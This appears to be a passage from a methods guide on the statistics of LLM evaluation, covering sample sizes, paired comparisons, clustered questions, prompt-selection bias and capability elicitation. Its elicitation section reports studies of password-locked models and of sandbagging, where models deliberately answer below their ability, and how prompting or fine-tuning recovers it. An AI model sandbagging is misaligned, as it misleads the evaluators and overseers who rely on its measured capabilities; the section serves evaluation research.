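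Earlier results can also help. When Cheng and colleagues added examples to GSM8K prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, 14% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Wang found across many tests that when two models have similar scores, the variance of their paired difference on one question is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy. At this Llama model's accuracy, that is 12%, which is fairly close to 14% even though the rule describes pairs of models and Cheng's comparison used two prompts on one model. Wang notes that the noise is higher on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance.

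Miller gives a more general planning formula and uses it to calculate how many questions are needed to detect a three-point difference between two models. The published answer is 969, but it rests on an arithmetic error. In the example, each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the covariance between them is 1/24, so the variance of the difference should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, not the 1/9 given in the paper. With the correct value, the answer is about 730. The formula is sound, and so is Miller's advice to calculate the minimum detectable effect before deciding whether a test is worth running.

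### Several comparisons at once

An evaluator who makes many comparisons will find some "significant" differences by luck. With 36 comparisons and no true differences, the 5% threshold would produce almost two false positives on average. In *evalci*, a paper about a free program for these calculations, Chandrahas (2026) compared every pair of nine models on their published MMLU scores, which gave 36 comparisons, and corrected for that number. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although the test has 14,042 questions. Those three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points.

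This doesn't make three of the eight rankings wrong or even doubtful, because each of the three gaps would pass the 5% threshold on its own. Chandrahas also had only the total scores, so the program had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions, and the paper presents its count of three as an upper bound. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing the answers would halve the variance, and all three gaps would then probably be significant even after the correction. Publishing the answers to individual questions would make it possible to check.

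Someone planning several comparisons needs a longer test. For ten comparisons, a simple correction lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.5%. This changes the 7.84 in the formula to 13.3, so the test needs 70% more questions.

### Tests with few questions

If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the standard error formula gives √(1 × 0/20) = 0. The 95% interval then runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never makes a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening on a 20-question test of how well models use software tools. Other intervals on the same test extended beyond the possible range of 0 to 100%.

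The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few questions, or accuracy close to 0 or 100%, the curve fits badly, and the standard error comes from the same unreliable score. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies would make the observed score reasonably likely:

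(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 20/(20 + 3.84), or about 84%, to 100%. A Bayesian interval based on a prior in which all accuracies are equally likely also starts at about 84%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated results, with true accuracies drawn at random between 0 and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They call this kind of failure "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for a shortfall of 2.5 percentage points. For a score of 75 out of 100, the usual interval and the Wilson interval differ by only about a point at each end. The difference matters more near 100%. At 96 out of 100, the usual interval runs from 92.2% to 99.8% and the Wilson interval from 90.2%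 to 98.4%. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no number of questions above which the usual method becomes safe. There is little reason to look for one, since the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate.

A gain measured on a longer test can have the same problem, because only the changed answers carry information about it. For example, Khan's gain from adding rules to GPT-4o's prompt came from four questions out of 100 and could easily be luck. But if no answers changed in the other direction, the usual interval would run from 0.2 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero. The sign test avoids this mistake because it can't reach the 5% level unless at least six answers change. When few answers change, the evaluator should use the exact sign test or the Bayesian method for paired results that Bowyer and colleagues provide as code.

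The usual formula for confidence intervals also doesn't apply to F1, because F1 isn't a simple average of right and wrong answers. Resampling the questions is a common substitute, but in small simulated tests it gave intervals that were too narrow, and a Bayesian interval worked better.

### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that the questions are unrelated. Many tests include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages, so a model that misunderstands the passage or question may get the whole group wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without accounting for such groups.

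| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error, points | With groups, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The standard error of a DROP score is about three times as large when the calculation accounts for groups of related questions, so the benchmark's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,030 unrelated ones.

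The loss depends on the number of questions per source, m, and on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance that lies between sources:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the model's results on questions from the same source are no more alike than its results on other questions, ρ is 0 and the grouping doesn't reduce the effective number of questions. If the model always gets either all or none of each source's questions right, ρ is 1 and the effective number of questions is just the number of sources.

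*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well this formula predicts the noise in real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns math problems into templates and makes many variants of each by changing names and numbers. When a small mathematics model answered 100 problems, one from each of 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws of problems. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the right score only 51% of the time.

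In that experiment ρ was about 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The textbook formula predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large as with 100 templates, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The 100 templates were a large share of the limited supply, so the score from them varied less than the formula assumes. After correcting for this, Qiu's predictions came within a few percent of the typical measured ratio.

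Whether questions share a source matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects. Differences between projects typically accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variance. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu could predict this from the public results of ten earlier systems, and results from three were nearly enough. The value of ρ varies between models as well as between tests, so it is best to recalculate it once the new results are available.

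Qiu measured ρ only for scores. The relevant ρ for a gain describes changes in correctness, and it could be different. If all ten variants of a problem are hard under both prompts, their shared difficulty makes the score noisy but not the gain. If the examples correct a misreading that the model makes on all ten, the answers will change together. An evaluator with the same number of questions from each source can average the gain within each source and calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages. This amounts to Miller's formula for grouped, paired results. The method needs a reasonable number of sources. When Qiu resampled whole templates from tests with only ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the right score 85% of the time.

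### Repeated answers

A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Scores therefore vary both because of the choice of questions and because of randomness in the answers. With R answers per question,

variance = (variance between questions + variance between answers/R)/n

Repeating the same questions reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers, while adding questions also reduces the variance that comes from the choice of questions. For a single score, repetition often improves precision only slightly. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the share of the variance that comes from the questions on a programming test and found values from 59% to 95%, depending on the model. Even unlimited repetition would reduce the standard error by only 23% when the share is 59%, and by less than 3% when it is 95%.

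Repeating questions helps more when measuring a gain, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between questions. Wang illustrates this with two typical models that each score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Method | Smallest significant difference, points |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 8 |
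| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 |

These differences would just reach significance. They would have to be about 40% larger to have an 80% chance of being detected. Miller's planning example shows a similar benefit. With 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, or from 12.9 to 6.8 after correcting the mistake in the variance.

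Miller advises against setting a model's temperature to zero as a way to remove noise without repeating questions. It makes the answers nearly deterministic, but it can increase the variance between questions. Suppose the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions of a true-or-false test. At zero temperature, the model would always get a question right if that chance was above 50% and always get it wrong otherwise. The variance between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and no amount of repetition could reduce it. Changing the temperature can also change the accuracy. Where the model answers in a single token, the evaluator can use the probability of the right answer as the score, which removes the randomness between answers without altering the model's behaviour.

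Asking the same questions repeatedly measures a model's accuracy on those questions more precisely, but doesn't show how it would do on others. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times with each of several prompts. Replacing "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, by as much as 60 points. With 100 answers per prompt, differences that large can't be chance. They balanced out across the whole test, so someone who repeated only a few questions many times could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about polite prompts.

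Collecting enough answers per question can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on every true-or-false question. Many answers per question would establish the one-point difference, but if each model gave its most common answer, both would score 100%. So the evaluator needs to decide separately whether a difference is large enough to matter.

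When every answer costs the same and more questions are available, one answer per question gives the most precise result. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves this and also works out the best number of repeats when each question has a fixed cost of its own:

R = √((cost of a question/cost of an answer) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variance that lies between questions. If ρ is one half and adding a question takes nine times as much compute as generating an answer, three answers per question is best. The proof deals with the compute needed to process the prompt, which can be high when the prompt contains many examples. The same calculation applies to paying experts to write new questions, where the ratio of question cost to answer cost may be far higher.

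### The examples are a second sample

A few-shot test samples both questions and examples. An evaluator who tries one set of examples on 10,000 questions will know precisely how well that set works. But the set may be unusually good or bad, and adding more questions won't correct for that, because they all use the same examples.

In Li and colleagues' tests, changing the examples or their order gave standard deviations of about two points, partly due to chance. If the true standard deviation between sets of examples is two points, a test with only one set has a standard error of at least two points for the average gain, however many questions it includes. Its minimum detectable effect is therefore at least 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points. This limit applies to claims about examples in general. Someone who has already settled on the exact prompt for a product needs to know only how that prompt performs,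 so one set is enough.

Ordinary error bars don't include the error from the choice of prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows in simulations that these error bars contain the true value less and less often as the number of questions grows, because they shrink while the error from the prompt stays the same.

Before prompting became common, researchers who retrained models on small sets of examples faced the same problem. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) treated the number of sets and the number of test questions per set as two parts of the sample size, and chose 90 sets to balance precision against compute. *Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) derived a similar two-part variance for image recognition and used 120 sets with more questions per set. Each new set required retraining, while extra questions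 took almost no compute. With prompting, a question takes about the same compute whether its examples are new or reused, so evaluators can change the examples much more often.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose the evaluator tries S sets of examples on the same n questions. Each question gets R answers with each set and R₀ answers under the zero-shot prompt. Adapting Messing's formula for prompt wordings to example sets, and adding a term for the baseline, gives

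variance of the gain = L/S + Q/n + I/(nS) + A/(nSR) + A₀/(nR₀)

L is the variance due to which set of examples is chosen. Q is how much the benefit of examples varies between questions, and I is how much particular sets suit particular questions. A and A₀ are the variances between repeated answers with and without examples, respectively. With one set and one answer under each prompt, Q + I + A + A₀ equals the d − g² in the simpler formula, which omits L.

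The table applies this to a budget of 4,000 answers, including those for the baseline. The variances are invented but match the earlier case of a 4-point gain with d at 16%. L is 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 2 points), Q is 0.03, I is 0.02, and A and A₀ are 0.054 each.

| Questions | Example sets | Answers per question with each set | Baseline answers per question | Standard error, points | Minimum detectable effect, points |
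|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 20, each used on 100 questions | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | A new set for every question | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

With only one set of examples, using ten times as many questions barely makes the score more precise, because most of the remaining variance comes from which examples were chosen. If only 200 questions exist, the evaluator should use a new set of examples for each run instead of repeating the same few-shot prompt. Either method gives another answer to each question, but changing the examples also averages out the effect of choosing a particular set.

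Drawing a new set of examples for every question gives the most precise average when both questions and examples are plentiful. But it doesn't show how much results vary between sets, which someone choosing a prompt will want to know. Testing several sets on the same questions shows this more clearly. The earlier plan of five sets and 500 questions would have a standard error of 1.7 points for the eight-example prompts in this case. Running the zero-shot prompt five times instead of once would reduce it to 1.4, and the study could use the improved baseline in every comparison.

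These calculations assume that the evaluator knows the variances. Messing recommends estimating them from a small pilot that pairs every question with every prompt, and tried this on 200 MMLU questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the accuracy, and four wordings of the prompt for under 3%. These results supported using all the available questions before adding wordings. Asking each question three times with a single wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same budget. Because this pilot varied only the wording and measured accuracy, an evaluator measuring gains from examples still needs a separate pilot to find L.

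Comparing two models' gains may double L as well as the other terms. Giving both models the same sets cancels the luck only if good sets are equally good for both, and Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well orders of examples worked for two sizes of GPT-3. The evaluator can check whether the luck cancels by calculating the difference between the models' gains for each set. If those differences vary much more than the number of questions would explain, adding sets will help more than adding questions.

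## Picking the final prompt and judging whether prompting was enough

An evaluator who has tested several prompts will usually want to report the one that scored highest. Its score probably overstates how well that prompt works, because the prompt came first partly by luck. The score may still be too low as a measure of the model, since none of the prompts may have drawn out its full ability. The evaluator has to deal with both errors because they don't reliably cancel out.

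### How luck raises the best score

Suppose ten prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator tests them on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selection bias, also known as the winner's curse, will typically give the winning prompt a score of about 77%, or 7 points too high.

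The real overstatement is usually smaller, because all the prompts face the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises all ten scores together and doesn't affect which prompt wins. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, then

overstatement = κ × √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n)

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of questions and κ is 1.54 for ten prompts. With ρ at 0.75, the overstatement is 3.5 points. Two prompts with that correlation differ in correctness on about 10.5% of the questions. The correlation can be lower. Cheng and colleagues' counts for Llama 3.1 8B with and without examples imply about 0.42, which would make the overstatement 5.4 points.

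The table gives the overstatement in points for equally good prompts with a true accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.75.

| Prompts tried | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,600 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Trying 100 prompts instead of ten raises the best score on 100 questions by about two points, even if none of the extra prompts is any better. A best score that rises slowly during a long search is therefore weak evidence that the search is finding better prompts.

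The bias is largest when accuracy is near 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there. With ten prompts and 100 questions, the bias is 3.8 points at 50% and 2.3 at 90%. An evaluator who tries ten prompts on both a weak model at 50% and a strong one at 90% could therefore see the weak model gain 1.5 points more, even if no prompt helps either model.

Running a prompt search for only one of the models distorts the comparison further. If two models are equally good and the evaluator picks the best of ten prompts for one of them, that model will lead by 3.5 points on average through luck. Testing both on new questions removes this false lead. But better prompts can also cause real changes in a ranking, as Aali and colleagues found, so each model should get its own search, with the same number of candidate prompts and the same selection questions.

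### When some prompts really are better

Some of the winner's lead may be real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates the real part from the luck:

overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × κ, where σ² = s² + e² and h = s²/σ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, and e is the standard deviation of the errors that the prompts don't share. If all the prompts are equally good, s and h are zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If s and e are both 2.3 points, the highest-scoring of ten prompts will beat the average prompt by about 5 points, and half of that lead will come from higher true accuracy.

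Keeping a new prompt only if it beats the old one adds to the bias. Suppose a change lowers true accuracy by 3 points and the measured difference has a standard error of 3 points. The new prompt will still score higher about 16% of the time, and in those cases the 3-point loss will look like a gain of 1.6 points on average.

Hu and Tang measured the effect by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions to improve them. In each round, the model was given some of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection questions. They then tested the final instruction on 600 questions not used in the search. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77,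 where the task is to sort bank customers' requests by topic, the score on 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the 600 questions fell by 0.6 points.

They found the same problem in GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts automatically. The table shows its average gains, in points, when it used 16 questions to choose between prompts.

| Task | Gain on the selection questions | Gain on new questions |
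|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

These figures show what happens when someone treats the program's own progress score as the result. They don't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which use separate test questions.

The formula is better for planning than for correcting a score afterwards. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, a version that accounts for the acceptance rule predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, close to the measured 9.1. But on Banking77 it predicted 7.0 points, and the actual overstatement was 12.9. For GEPA, where the overstatement was large, the actual figure was up to 1.9 times the prediction. GEPA reuses its selection questions throughout the search, whereas the formula assumes new ones.

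### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The reliable remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. With 500 questions, an evaluator might use 200 to compare prompts and keep 300 for the final test. The evaluator should also score the baseline prompt on those 300, and should keep questions based on the same passage or template in the same set. If the evaluator revises the prompt because of a disappointing final score, the 300 questions have been used to select the prompt, and the next score should come from new ones.

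Even a small final test makes the reported gain more accurate. When Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take a few hundred questions.

Using separate questions corrects the reported score but doesn't necessarily lead to a better prompt. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a new instruction on half of the selection questions and keeping it only if it scored higher on the other half as well. The final instructions were on average 1.6 points less accurate than those from the simpler rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

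When questions are scarce, an evaluator can split them repeatedly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a version of this called SIREN. It starts after the search, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of questions that the search didn't use. It then works as follows:

1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on one half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
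3. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main tests, and average the results.

SIREN computes a confidence interval by estimating how much each question affected the result, through both the scores and the weights, and then randomly varying those contributions.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, with 11 open models. They searched for prompts either at random or with DSPy, a toolkit that writes and tests prompts. The table shows how many points three ways of reporting differed from their reference score.

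| Test and search method | Best score on all questions | Best on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The first column reflects more than luck. The reference is the result of SIREN's own weighting rule over 100,000 random splits, not accuracy on new questions, so SIREN was almost bound to come close to it. The rule also barely favours good prompts. With the published settings, if one prompt scores 40% and another scores 30%, their weights are 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference is therefore close to the average accuracy of the shortlist, and a prompt that really is better than average will seem to have an inflated score.

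The difference between the first two columns, 0.7 to 0.9 points, is a better estimate of how much luck raised the winning prompt's score. Both methods pick a single winner, but only the second tests it on questions that weren't used to pick it. Some of the difference is probably because choosing a prompt is less reliable with only half the questions.

The choice of reference can reverse a conclusion. On one mathematics test, a Yi model scored 19.6% with its default prompt. The reference for the tuned prompts was 19.3%, so the paper counts tuning as a slight loss. But choosing the best prompt on one half of the test and scoring it on the other half gave 21.1% on average, so someone who planned to use the best prompt would probably have gained from tuning.

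For an evaluator who will use only one prompt, the more relevant estimate comes from picking the best prompt on one half of each split and averaging the winners' scores on the other halves. Its confidence intervals need some care, because in Xu and colleagues' simulations, the intervals for this kind of choice contained the right value only 89.8% of the time when prompts were nearly tied, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for weighted choices.

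### Fine-tuning as a check on prompting

A score on new questions still reflects only the best prompt the evaluator found. To check whether the model can do more, the evaluator can fine-tune a copy on a few dozen correct answers and test it on other questions. That is usually too few answers to teach a difficult skill from nothing, so if accuracy rises far above the best prompt's score, the model probably had the ability already and the prompts failed to bring it out.

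Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, so an evaluator without the password would see a weak model. Prompting can miss an ability hidden this way, but fine-tuning on a few good answers can recover it.

Prompting can also fall short when nobody has hidden a capability in the model. In 2023, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reported that few-shot prompting rivalled fine-tuning only in the largest models tested. Those models are now several generations old, but the result is a reason to be more careful about prompting scores from small models.

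Newer results suggest that neither method is always stronger. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. They gave four models an incentive to answer wrongly, then tried to recover the lost accuracy. One of their baseline methods was to put five examples in the prompt. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU.

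| Model | No countermeasure | Five examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 |

(Llama's last score comes from a lighter method that trains only a small set of added parameters.)

Five examples recovered most of Qwen's ability and almost none of Llama's, and they lowered Mistral's score. An evaluator who relied on them would have ranked Qwen far above the other three, although fine-tuning shows that all four could answer most of the questions. Fine-tuning was unreliable too. Qwen's fine-tuned accuracy had a spread of 19 points over five runs and averaged less than its score with five examples.

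If the parser is working, a score well below chance is evidence of hidden ability. Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores 15.6% must often be avoiding the right answer, unless many of its outputs were unreadable.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two Mistral models with password locks. Five examples in the prompt raised their accuracy to 57.8% and 51.4%, while full fine-tuning reached only 28.2% and 17.8%. This contrasts with the 2024 result and shows that failed fine-tuning doesn't prove that the ability is missing. An evaluator who can use both methods should try each and base the estimate on the higher score.

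All these models were instructed or trained to fail, so the results are weak evidence of how often prompting misses abilities in ordinary models. When fine-tuning improves an ordinary model, the training may have either revealed a skill or taught it. Trying several amounts of training data can help distinguish the two. If accuracy jumps after 16 examples and then levels off, the model probably already had the skill. If accuracy keeps rising over thousands of examples, the model is probably learning the task, as Llama 2 seems to have done on SNLI. The evaluator should also check how much of the jump comes from more readable answers.

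*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) covers using such evidence to argue that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks. It accepts fine-tuning as evidence that elicitation was adequate, but notes that someone with better training examples might get better performance. As a precaution, it suggests setting a low threshold for treating the model as dangerous. It also recommends giving independent reviewers the transcripts of individual runs and a full account of the elicitation.

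### How much effort is enough

The purpose of the measurement determines when an evaluator can stop trying new prompts. Someone who wants a model to label documents only needs it to be good enough for that task. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend setting a target in advance and stopping once the model reaches it. In their running example, rating how specific students' goals are, agreement among human experts was above 0.85, so they expect about the same from a model. Setting the target in advance also discourages endless tuning on the same questions.

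This rule doesn't work for a claim that a model lacks an ability, because the evaluator may have stopped searching too soon. The argument for such a claim depends on how thorough the search was.

Under AISI's protocol, evaluators doing a thorough search should find and fix gross failures, give the model suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. They should also keep test material out of the data used to develop the method, and record failed attempts as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats some of its advice as evolving norms.

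No one can try every possible prompt. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind writes that there is "no clear boundary" for how much elicitation to do, because further improvement is always possible. It aims to find the score that a motivated attacker could reach with comparable effort. One cautious policy would be to put in more effort than any likely attacker, allowing for the quality of the work, but Google DeepMind considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of safety researchers' time. It leaves open the question of how much effort is enough.

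Matching elicitation effort to likely attackers is useful only if the evaluator describes those attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 75% for linking its elicitation to the resources of people who might misuse the model. It recommends more detail on those resources and on how much computing power the developer uses for fine-tuning.

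Evidence from automatic searches suggests that prompting alone soon brings diminishing returns. When Hu and Tang used Qwen3.5-4B, the first round of rewriting produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, and at most a fifth of the later versions improved on the one before. More than doubling GEPA's budget left its gain on TREC at about 19 points. These were short tasks with simple starting instructions, so longer searches may help more on harder tasks. But if several rounds produce no gain larger than chance would, fine-tuning, tools or more reasoning are probably a better use of the remaining effort.

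In a workable plan, the evaluator decides in advance how many prompts to try, which questions to use to choose among them, which other methods to try, and how small an improvement to treat as none. If the budget runs out while accuracy on new questions is still rising, the evaluator can report that the search stopped early, but not that the model has reached its limit.

### A score belongs to a set-up

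Published results often leave out the details readers need to judge the prompting effort. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They could retrieve the full text of about a quarter and used a DeepSeek model to extract the details. The table shows how many papers gave each detail, out of those where it applied.

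| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A reader could easily take a failure by one older model, given a plain prompt and no tools, as a limit of the whole technology. The audit doesn't show that any of these conclusions are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with better models or methods.

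Their estimate of how outdated the tested models were is less certain. The median paper used a model 10.45 points behind the best one available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For most papers, they had to guess the test date, usually as 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in this analysis that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

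They also estimate that poorer settings could reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. The 9.9% figure is only an illustration. It multiplies nine reductions as if they were independent. Six of them are estimates from related tests, and the three measured ones also involve a change of model.

Suppose an evaluator tests the same model with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The model scores 60% with a standard harness used for every model, and 97% with one that its developer built to help it keep track of long tasks.

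Both scores are valid, and the 37-point difference between them doesn't show progress over time. The 60% score is fairer for comparing the model with other companies' models, while the 97% score is better evidence of what it can do with suitable support. Comparing the 97% with another model's score on the standard harness would repeat the error of tuning the set-up for only one model.

### What a report must state

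Gringras and Salahshoor propose three core items for every paper: the exact model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that this takes about two sentences. A study that measures gains from prompting needs to give more:

- **Model and date:** the exact version and when the test took place.
- **Set-up:** every prompt in full, including the examples and their order, with the reasoning setting, token limit, tools and harness.
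- **Scoring:** how the program read the answers, and the share it couldn't read under each prompt.
- **Results:** the baseline, the gain and its uncertainty, with the number of questions and sets of examples.
- **Selection:** how many prompts the evaluator tried for each model, which questions decided the winner, and its score on questions that didn't.
- **Further elicitation:** what else the evaluator tried, including fine-tuning and failed attempts, and why the search stopped.
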